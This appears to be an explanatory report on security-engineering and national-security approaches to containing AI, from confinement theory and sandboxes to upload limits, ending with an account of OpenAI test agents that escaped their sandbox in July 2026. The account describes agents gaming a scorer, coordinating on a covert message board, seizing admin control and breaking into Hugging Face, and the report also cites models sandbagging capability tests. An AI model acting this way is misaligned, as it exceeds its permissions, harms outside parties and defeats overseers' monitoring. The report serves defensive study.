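# Security engineering and national security approaches to containing a dangerous AI

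## What does containing an AI mean, and what is the threat?

Containing an AI system means keeping its effects, and any copies of it, within boundaries set by its operators. Most people who work on this problem come from two older fields. Security engineers protect computers, laboratories and weapons by limiting what any person or program can reach. National security planners prepare governments for events that may never happen but would leave little time to react. The problem became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

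### What there is to contain

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from the US research institute RAND, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Physically, the model is a file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a neural network consists of layers of small processing units, that each connection between units has a strength, or weight, and that training adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes. Anyone who copies the trained weights can run the model. Producing them takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

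Copying a model's weights is far cheaper than training them. Many leading developers keep their weights secret, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI published those of a very large model in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's download page, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (for present purposes, weights). The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor. It would fit on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection could transfer it in about three and a half hours. Running the model is harder than storing it, since Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. A thief would need far more than a laptop, but only a tiny fraction of the hardware used in training.

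An AI model is stored as a file, which has effects only when chips load it and other software carries its output somewhere. A popular model runs as many copies at once, spread over many machines, so shutting down one machine doesn't stop it. Its developer also keeps snapshots from different points in training, test versions, and further models derived from it. For example, according to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, staff had reported by July 23 that every job running on the model family in question was shut down. They later found one more snapshot, carrying light traffic, and stopped it on July 29. OpenAI had initially missed this snapshot even though it was searching its own computers and had every legal right to do so.

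The effects a running copy can have depend on what people connect to it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. An agent is a model given tools and left to carry out a task over many steps. The tools might be a browser, a memory and a command line, and they often come with credentials, the passwords and digital keys that other computers accept as proof of permission. Developers commonly run agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment for untrusted code or agents. Containment has to cover both the stored file and the running process, because securing the file does not limit what the process can do.

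### Where the danger comes from

An outsider may steal the model's weights, somebody with legitimate access may misuse the model, or the model itself may act beyond the bounds its operators set. The defences against these threats differ, so it is a mistake to treat them as one, as public discussion often does.

Theft is the most familiar of the three to security engineers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of the RAND study, reports 38 distinct routes of attack, open to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the study, which sorts defences into five security levels.

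Customers may misuse a model, but employees are often better placed to do so. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any release, and that some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. The paper's examples of a model acting out of bounds include deliberately underperforming on tests, sabotaging the training of later models, and trying to copy out its own weights.

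A filter that refuses requests for help with biological weapons may work quite well against a customer, but it does nothing against a thief who steals the model's weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that many safeguards sit in the weights or in parts closely tied to them, so whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. The filter also doesn't help when an agent, partway through an ordinary software task, picks up a password it shouldn't use, because nobody made a forbidden request. Encrypting the stored weights hinders the thief but does not restrict the customer or the agent.

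Specialists disagree about how to classify a model that acts outside its permitted limits, and the classification affects which rules apply. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that a model at work inside a government agency is a new kind of insider. An insider threat is harm done by someone, or something, that already has legitimate access. AI models now run on the US military's classified networks, so they already have such access. The US government's definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so the argument holds even if a model has no malice or motive. Yet most official definitions of an insider refer to a person, and the programmes that vet and monitor staff may not cover the AI models those staff work with. Delaney and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories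 to guard against insider threats, including self-copying and sabotage by models.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risks from human insiders and misbehaving AI "functionally indistinguishable". That may be true of the damage, but it is less convincing for the safeguards. An agency can interview a person's former colleagues, and fear of prison can deter that person. Neither safeguard applies to a model, and a single fault may be present in every running copy. But an agency can test a model with the same staged temptation ten thousand times, which it could not do with an employee. Delaney and colleagues assess the means, motive and opportunity of human insiders and misbehaving AI separately, which seems more useful for choosing safeguards.

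It is uncertain how much repeated testing helps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat" in which training leaves a model with subtly wrong goals, but the model behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only in use. No test before deployment can detect such a model, because passing the tests is part of its definition, and this leaves open how common such models are. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, which makes the possibility harder to dismiss. The evidence that Pistillo and colleagues cite for sabotage and blackmail comes mainly from staged laboratory settings, and they acknowledge that it may not carry over to real use. The OpenAI incident, a month after their June 2026 memorandum, also began as a test, but the agents broke into real outside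 computers.

The gravest version of this danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They add that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others consider human extinction a credible outcome. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes a broader definition from a US Senate bill, which would include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The July 2026 incident would meet the bill's definition but not Bengio and colleagues'.

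Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control rather than a single threshold. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The OpenAI incident was probably a deviation. The grades make it easier to take such an event seriously without treating it as the start of a catastrophe.

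### How a security engineer reasons

A security engineer begins with a threat model, which states what needs protecting, from whom, and what abilities the attacker is assumed to have. Without one, nobody can say whether a system is secure. A lock protects a server room against a burglar but not against a technician with a key. A mistake in the threat model also affects every defense based on it. OpenAI designed its test environment around the danger as it understood it at the time. It later concluded that defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated intrusion needs continuous human direction, proceeds linearly, or runs only as fast as human attention allows. These assumptions had been reasonable for human attackers.

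The attack surface is every point at which an attacker could try to get in or a confined program could try to get out: network connections, logins, installed software, and employees who answer the phone. Security engineers try to shrink it, but AI companies are under pressure to expand it, because a model that reviews code or monitors security is useful only if it can reach the code and the security systems. Delaney and colleagues observe that the attack surface grows with each such use.

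Where a connection has to stay, the rule is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. Stix and colleagues adapt this to AI by distinguishing a system's affordances (the resources and openings available to it) from its permissions (the actions its operators authorise it to take). The operator asks whether the task requires a given affordance and, if so, restricts the permissions that go with it. An agent that summarises a hospital's accident reports has to read them, but it doesn't have to edit them, send email or browse the web. If it can't do those things, a fault in the model or a trick by an outsider will probably result only in a bad summary. Stix and colleagues concentrate on access because researchers still have a limited understanding of how a model's capabilities and inclinations lead to loss of control, whereas an operator can already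 read a list of permissions. However, each permission withheld also makes the system somewhat less useful, and they expect economic and strategic incentives to favour granting more access.

Engineers assume that any one barrier may fail, so they arrange several so that a single failure does not cause disaster. This practice is called defence in depth. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if one stolen password opens all three, the second and third add no protection against someone who has it. This is why OpenAI now asks for controls that overlap and are also independent of one another. The calculation also understates the risk because it treats failures as random, while attackers search for weaknesses. OpenAI warns that a group of agents may find and use one misconfiguration in an environment that is otherwise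 perfectly set up.

Security engineers assume that some barrier will fail or already has. For example, they suppose that an agent has taken over its sandbox and ask what it could reach from there, how soon anybody would notice, and what the staff on duty could switch off. If they have no good answers, the design relies on the sandbox alone, however many other security products the company has bought.

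### How a national security planner reasons

Planners start from the possibility that all of this fails. They tend to consider capability before intent, so they ask what a rival's missiles could hit before asking whether the rival means to fire them. Intentions are hard to observe and can change in a week, while arsenals take years to build and leave traces. This approach suits AI in one respect, because a planner need not settle whether a model "wants" anything. But a system that is good at repairing software is usually good at breaking it, so judging by capability alone would class most useful models as threats. AI capabilities can also arrive within months, inside a private company, and measurements of them are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would bring restrictions.

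*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply this kind of planning to AI and is now mostly of historical interest. It describes three scenarios and discusses how the US government would notice each emergency and what it could then do. In the first, a company uses its newest model to automate AI research, progress speeds up tenfold, and the company loses control of the system. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a similar model with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within a few months somebody finds a cheap way around the safeguards against biological weapons. The scenarios match the three directions of threat fairly closely, except that publishing the weights makes everyone an authorised user.

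They required scenarios to be plausible, not certain, which is the normal standard for worst-case planning. They thought a government might have only days or weeks to respond, and for the runaway research project they set out steps for the first 48 hours: halt development, secure the weights, and bring AI and security experts together. For theft, they focused almost entirely on prevention because nobody can recall stolen weights. Most of the weaknesses they found were mundane. The government might not hear of a danger in time, a junior official might not know whom to tell, or a senior one might not see why it mattered. Even if the warning got through, there might be no plan to carry out. They also considered continuity of government, the ability of lawful institutions to keep working through a crisis, and sketched a case in which a company's leaders use a powerful model to overpower the state.

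In the first scenario, the company's safety staff fear that the model may soon hack its way out of a secure research space. Two years later, OpenAI's agents did leave their sandbox, but they were looking for the answers to a test, whereas the escape in the scenario is a step towards taking over the world. Wasil and colleagues themselves called their takeover story unlikely. Planning around plausible scenarios gives governments no way to rank them or decide how much to spend on each. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may be left exposed if they wait for proof.

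Later work pays more attention to managing consequences. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience as a core part of national AI strategy. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, goes furthest, and uses "containment" more narrowly than engineers do, to mean stopping an incident already under way by cutting off the computing, networks or power that the AI depends on. Such measures could themselves do enormous harm, so Gruetzemacher wants governments to strengthen food supplies, medicine supply chains and power systems in advance, partly because leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the country can get through it.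 The framework excludes detection and verification, which is a large omission because much of Wasil and colleagues' concern was that the people able to give the order might not hear of the danger in time.

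## How do engineers confine a program they do not trust?

By the early 1970s, organisations were sharing large computers with people and programs they had no reason to trust. The ideas researchers developed then still shape the sandboxes used to confine AI agents.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A tax program, for example, has to read the customer's accounts but must not pass them to the person who wrote the program. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can send information only to the customer. Lampson pointed out that the customer can see the wrong answer when a program does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

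Some leaks are easy to imagine, such as a message to the program's owner or a file left where the owner can read it. An operating system can block these fairly simply once its designers have thought of them. Other leaks use an output the program is supposed to produce. If the owner charges for each run, the size of the bill could encode information about the accounts. Restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

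Covert channels, which are paths that were never meant to carry information, are the hardest to deal with. In Lampson's example, a busy program slows down everything else on a shared machine, and anyone running a second program can measure the slowdown. This signal is faint and noisy, but information theory shows that suitable coding can still get a message through reliably, though more slowly, as long as the effect isn't zero.

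Engineers can narrow covert channels but rarely close them, because anything that two programs share lets one affect the other. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The operating system could mask the signal by slowing programs down or adding pointless disk accesses, but this might greatly reduce performance. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. How much that helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 250,000 years to leak, while a 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes.

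Lampson also considered total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, but judged it "quite impractical" because even reading a disk involves the operating system. Lampson concluded that a confined program could call other programs if each was either confined as well or trusted. Practical designs have had some trusted part ever since, so their security depends heavily on how large that part is and on the reasons for trusting it.

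### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report to the US Air Force, proposed a reference monitor as the trusted part of a computer system. This mechanism checks every attempt to reach a file, program or device against a list of what each user or program may do. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. Its existing defences kept outsiders away from the computer but did little about a "malicious user" who had a legitimate account and could write programs.

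The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended the check whenever the operating system did something on the user's behalf, so the monitor was not always invoked. The operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

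The panel put little faith in hiring experts to attack a system and then repairing the flaws they found. Every such team it knew of had succeeded. Even if a team failed, the panel said, the system's security would still be unknown. Similarly, testers' failure to find flaws in an AI sandbox is weak evidence that it is secure, especially if the model inside is better than they are at finding them.

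A reference monitor only has to refuse any action that is not on a list of permitted actions. It does not have to predict what a program will do, so the limits that computability theory places on such predictions do not rule it out. The requirement that the monitor be small enough to check thoroughly has been harder to meet, since the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls memory, processors and devices) now has tens of millions of lines of code.

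### From a shared machine to an air gap

Engineers have several ways to reduce what an untrusted program shares with everything else. The mildest is to run it as a restricted process, which has its own private memory and gives up access to most of the operating system's services before any risky code starts. The engineer still has to trust the whole kernel and the remaining services. The program loses little usefulness unless it needs a blocked service.

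A container adds a private view of files, network connections and installed software, so an agent can install packages and change its environment much as it could on its own machine. But the containers on a machine normally share one kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can expose all of them. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) writes that the usual combination of kernel, container software and surrounding proxies is too much to verify and has a long record of escapes. Developers use containers anyway because they lose little speed or convenience by doing so.

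A virtual machine has its own operating system, and a layer of software called a hypervisor divides the physical computer between several virtual machines. A program that takes over its operating system is still inside the virtual machine. The engineer has to trust the hypervisor, the processor and the software that handles shared devices, and the virtual machine needs extra memory and time to start. Shared devices are a particular problem for AI, which often runs on accelerators such as graphics processors. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) noted that the drivers for graphics processors are very complicated and unavoidably need low-level access to the hardware. They also searched a public database of security flaws and found that critical flaws had been discovered in the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualisation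 product they looked at.

Giving the program its own hardware removes the covert channels that run through shared processors and memory. Engineers must still trust the network between the machines, the firmware inside them and the people who maintain them. The main drawback is cost, because nobody else can use the spare capacity. Anderson's panel thought secure sharing might save the Air Force 20 to 40 percent of the cost of its classified computing. That estimate also covered other expenses, such as clearing every user to the highest level, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of separation.

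*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes doing much of this inside one machine. The model's program would run on some processor cores and the hypervisor on others, with separate memory and no wiring that would let the model reach the hypervisor's cores or memory. The hypervisor could pause the model's cores and inspect them, and every request to a graphics processor or network card would pass through it. This is a sensible answer to covert channels through shared hardware, but it needs new chips, and Mickens and colleagues concede that it would make models more expensive to run. Graphics processors do most of a model's computation, so checking each request to them could slow a large model considerably. The paper gives no measurements.

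A one-way data link, or data diode, is hardware that can carry data in only one direction. It might be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the link only carries data in, operators can feed a model documents but get no answers over it. If it only carries data out, they can read the model's answers and nobody outside can send it commands, but the answers themselves may do harm. Neither setup allows a conversation, and the sender can't confirm that a file arrived. The engineer has to trust that the link is the only connection and that the software reading the output handles it safely.

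An air gap is the absence of any network connection. Its security depends on the people and objects that cross it, such as repair staff and portable drives, and the Stuxnet sabotage program did cross one. An air-gapped model cannot use the web or outside tools or serve remote customers, and staff have to carry in every update. Babcock and colleagues note that disconnecting a laboratory does not stop an AI from falsifying its own tests, interfering with the monitoring or altering the hardware it runs on. A disconnected laboratory therefore still needs sandboxes.

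Most real systems have a deliberate opening, because a program is useless if nobody can communicate with it. That opening needs at least as much attention as the barriers around the program. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox through a flaw in its only permitted connection.

### What a proof can guarantee

Anderson's panel wanted a monitor small enough to check completely. The best-known modern attempt is seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code that does only the most basic jobs and leaves the rest to programs running on top of it. Those programs can act only through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each grant specific rights to a particular object. For example, a program without a capability for the network cannot reach the network.

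The developers of the seL4 kernel have used formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that code matches a precise specification. According to the seL4 project, the proofs show that the kernel's code does exactly what the specification states. In some configurations they also show that one program can't change another's data, interfere with its resources or obtain its secrets without authorisation. Nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the main proof was finished in 2009, but defects have been found in unverified parts, including the support for several processor cores and the code that starts the machine. This contrast is good evidence that the proofs prevent defects, but only in the code they cover.

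seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those boundaries. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works correctly and that nobody has altered. They also assume that any device able to write directly to memory behaves itself. The proof about secrets leaves out timing channels, the family to which Lampson's example of system load belongs. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes continuing work on timing channels and on proofs for concurrent code. For AI this leaves a large gap, because a server that runs a big model has many cores and is full of accelerators that write directly to memory.

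Formally verified isolation is now used in commercial cloud computing. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a small verified layer that sits beneath its hypervisor and separates customers' virtual machines. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reports proofs that each machine's private data stays hidden from the others and unaffected by them, provided the modelling assumptions are accurate. InfoQ (2026) reported that this was the first formally verified isolation of its kind in production at a major public cloud. According to a 2026 paper, also titled *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026), the models and proofs had grown from 260,000 lines to about 330,000 but did not yet cover the management of PCI devices. Accelerators are normally attached to servers through PCI, so for now the proofs are probably more useful for confining an agent's tools,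 which run on ordinary processors, than for confining the model itself.

Alhindi tried something close to this in November 2026, by placing AI agents on seL4 and giving each one capabilities for particular tools. The test was AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7% of the time when it could call only the functions its task needed. Some attacks failed because the model happened not to follow the planted instructions, so the kernel accounts for only part of the drop. In a harsher test, a script took complete control of the agent's program and attempted every call the attack required, and the kernel still blocked 73% of attacks.

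All the attacks that got through used functions the task needed. About half of the attacks that fooled the model used the function for sending money, which the agent had so that it could pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient. No kernel proof helps here, because the kernel checks only whether the agent may make payments, not whether a particular payment is right.

Narrow permissions can also fail when agents work together. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a company's suppliers, and gave each agent suitably narrow permissions. But the agents had to pass text to one another, and a malicious email led the team to change a supplier's bank details in 7 of 40 runs. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the email with a simple program that extracted four fields from each invoice, and no bank details were changed in another 40 runs. However, the new team could no longer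 handle suppliers' questions.

The 7% figure is close to a best case. Alhindi took each list of permitted functions from the benchmark's own solutions, whereas a real administrator would have to guess in advance and would probably allow more. The agents all used the same small model, which ran elsewhere and communicated with them over a network. The prototype was also not one of seL4's verified configurations, so the experiment is evidence about narrow permissions more than about mathematical proof.

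Formal verification has always required a lot of expert labour, but AI may be changing that. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. An AI can write the proof even for a barrier meant to hold an AI, because a small, separate program checks the proof and nobody has to trust its author. People still have to make sure that the theorem states the property they care about and that its assumptions are true of the actual machine.

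### Limiting how much can leave

Lampson's less demanding option, limiting the rate of leakage, suits model weights unusually well because they are so large. Ryan Greenblatt made this point in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). If the servers can send out only a limited amount of data each day, even an attacker who controls all of them can't take the weights quickly.

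A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. Stealing the file over a connection limited to 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 1 gigabit per second, it takes about 2.2 hours. The slower limit gives the defenders three months to notice the theft and cut the connection.

An upload limit like this comes close to meeting Anderson's requirements if all outgoing data has to pass through one device and the servers can't change that device's settings. The device only has to count the data passing through it, so it is far easier to check than an operating system. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this purpose.

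Any limit on outgoing data must still let customers receive their answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, roughly estimate that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day, about as much data as the weights of a leading model. If all of that text left through one connection, a limit high enough to serve customers would also let a thief take the weights in about a day. Spreading the work over several data centres allows a lower limit at each, though a thief with access to all of them could take part of the file from each. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues suggest compressing the text before it leaves, which would allow a lower limit. But thieves can compress the weights too, and they may accept a slightly damaged copy. If they could make the file sixteen times smaller, a theft that would have taken 93 days would take six.

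Rate limits protect a model's weights far better than they restrain a running model, because even a strict limit lets through short messages that can do other kinds of harm. A sixteen-character password is 128 bits and passes through the 1-megabit connection in about an eighth of a millisecond. A persuasive message of 2,000 characters takes about 16 milliseconds. An instruction to transfer money or switch off a pump is about as small.

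### The first proposals for AI

To stop a harmful message by limiting output, an operator would have to cut the output to almost nothing, as some of the first proposals for confining AI did. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied Lampson's problem to an AI more intelligent than its keepers. One measure from this work, as Babcock and colleagues describe it, restricts the AI to a small number of yes-or-no answers and securely shuffles them before anyone sees them. Twenty such answers carry at most 20 bits, which leaves very little room for persuasion. Useful work is limited too, since an AI that designed a new drug could not describe it.

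Yampolskiy did not expect confinement to last, and meant the protocol to delay the harm from a dangerous AI while people got some benefit from it. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy calls secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

Babcock and colleagues also saw containment as a temporary tool, but they worried more about whether anybody would use it. They classed the yes-or-no scheme as heavy containment, which there is strong theoretical reason to believe would hold even a superintelligent system. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware or constant outside supervision, might raise costs but would keep them within the same order of magnitude. Light containment meant convenient tools like firewalls, software sandboxes and virtual machines. They thought these tools were unlikely to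 hold a superintelligence, but might hold a weaker system or protect a team that had made a breakthrough without realising it.

Babcock and colleagues argued that a container that gets in the way is itself dangerous, because a researcher who runs into its limits may disable something critical to get the work done. That argument still holds, but other parts of their work are dated. They pictured an AI in a laboratory, with a few carefully screened people talking to it and control over everything it learned. Companies now train models on enormous amounts of public text, much of it about computers and human psychology, and then sell access to the public. Babcock and colleagues would have called most of the barriers around those models light. They had expected competition to push developers this way, since anyone who adopted heavy containment during a race would fall behind.

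## What happened when OpenAI's models left their test environment in July 2026?

OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what the public knows about the timing comes from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, so it is largely the company's account of its own mistakes.

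### The barriers

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with the filters on. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never meant to release it.

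With the filters off, safety depended on the test environment. Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact other agents. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal service, which could reach the internet. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated".

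In Lampson's terms, the package service was a trusted part of the system, but it was ordinary third-party software rather than the small, fully checked component that Anderson's panel had wanted. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used its connection to reach the internet. Because all the agents shared the service, one agent could also leave something there for another to find.

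### Two months of warnings

The trouble began during training on May 8, according to OpenAI, when an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed files it couldn't download. It tried to get online through the package service and failed. On May 12 another agent left a note in the service asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they had an improvised message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet through the service. Around that time an internal team saw some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

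On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

In hindsight this looks like the worst decision of the incident, because the responders already had most of the important facts. OpenAI gives no reason for it. Perhaps the hacking looked normal to the responders because it happened during a hacking test.

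The agents kept going for another week, until their activity overloaded the service and took it down late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 took the service offline after finding that intruders had administrator control. Over the next day or so, they rebuilt it, blocked the flaw they knew about, and removed a credential that many agents had shared. Testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart, but says the leaders handling the July 5 incident were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. Other staff had seen the board in May and again in June.

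The repair also did not change the models. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the internet were accessible. It later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and that their more serious unauthorised communication had risen sharply. So the agents using the rebuilt service had already learned to look for ways past its restrictions. They regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on July 8 and had a new message board that afternoon.

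OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should have".

### The attack and its discovery

Agents that were stuck on their tasks guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful material about the test. On July 11 they began running their own commands on its production servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of linked machines). They also downloaded four private code repositories. The attack ended on July 13.

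Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, the company had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose AI was responsible. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked them because a defender's logs of an attack look much like an attack. They then used an open-weight model on their own computers to reconstruct the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken days.

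OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI began a separate investigation after an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced some of the credentials, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced this on July 21. For five days, the authorities had a report of a sophisticated attack by an unknown party. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as seeing "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, but nobody could have known that during those five days.

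The delays, worked out from OpenAI's dates, were as follows:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees the message board and internet access (about May 26) | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack (July 20) | About 55 days |
| Alert after which the run continues (June 27) | Agents run commands at Hugging Face (July 11) | 14 days |
| Testing restarts (July 7) | Agents are back online (July 8) | About a day at most |
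| Agents are back online (July 8) | OpenAI's next reported alert (July 19) | 11.5 days |
| Agents run commands at Hugging Face (July 11) | The same alert (July 19) | Nearly 8 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure (July 16) | OpenAI makes the connection (July 20) | 4 days |
| The alert (July 19, 12:03 UTC) | Staff begin stopping the runs (17:37 UTC) | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The response took five and a half hours, which is respectable against a human intruder. But in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took administrator control of a research cluster. Anyone with those credentials may be able to interfere with the monitoring tool as well as the systems it monitors.

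The three alerts OpenAI describes, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, all came on weekends, and most of the attack on Hugging Face also happened over a weekend. OpenAI does not list the timing among the causes, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Stopping the models

By the end of July 20, OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. It had also cut off the research sandboxes' access to the package service and their outbound network access. By July 23, staff had reported that the research model's whole family was shut down, and the company had locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) on the main model and models derived from it. The overlooked snapshot described earlier, which had light traffic, was found on July 29.

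If every job had stopped by July 23, there should have been little left to stop on July 25 and nothing on July 29. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. The most likely explanation is that staff shut down every copy they knew about but had an incomplete list.

A shutdown order covers only the copies of a model that someone has listed. For a model under development, the list has to include every stored snapshot, every job that has loaded one, and every model derived from it, and name the person who can stop each. Researchers create new snapshots all the time, so a list drawn up during an emergency will probably have gaps. Copies with little traffic are especially easy to overlook in the usage figures. OpenAI afterwards moved the model family's snapshots into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations, which should make the list much easier to maintain.

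The inventory also has to cover what agents leave behind. On July 19, a different internal model in a separate test run found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down the first group of agents would not have prevented this.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited in two outside organisations: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed upload limits to protect model weights. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

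The investigators, METR and Redwood, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had said in July that they wanted to steal test solutions. Many ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required strings without solving the tasks, but a published paper about the test had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each string. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers to get around this check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

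Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Running many agents therefore adds little protection if they are copies of the same one or two models, since they are likely to give in to the same pressure.

METR's report is good evidence about what the agents did, but it leaves out what OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions in advance, and the questions excluded its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It acknowledges that it made some judgement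 calls in drafting partly because it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though that model had taken part in the attack.

An accident investigator would most want to ask about people's decisions to let the tests continue on June 27 and to restart them on July 7. OpenAI's account is the only source on both decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for "NTSB-level access", a reference to the US agency that investigates transport accidents. That seems a fair standard for an incident that harmed another company.

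### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

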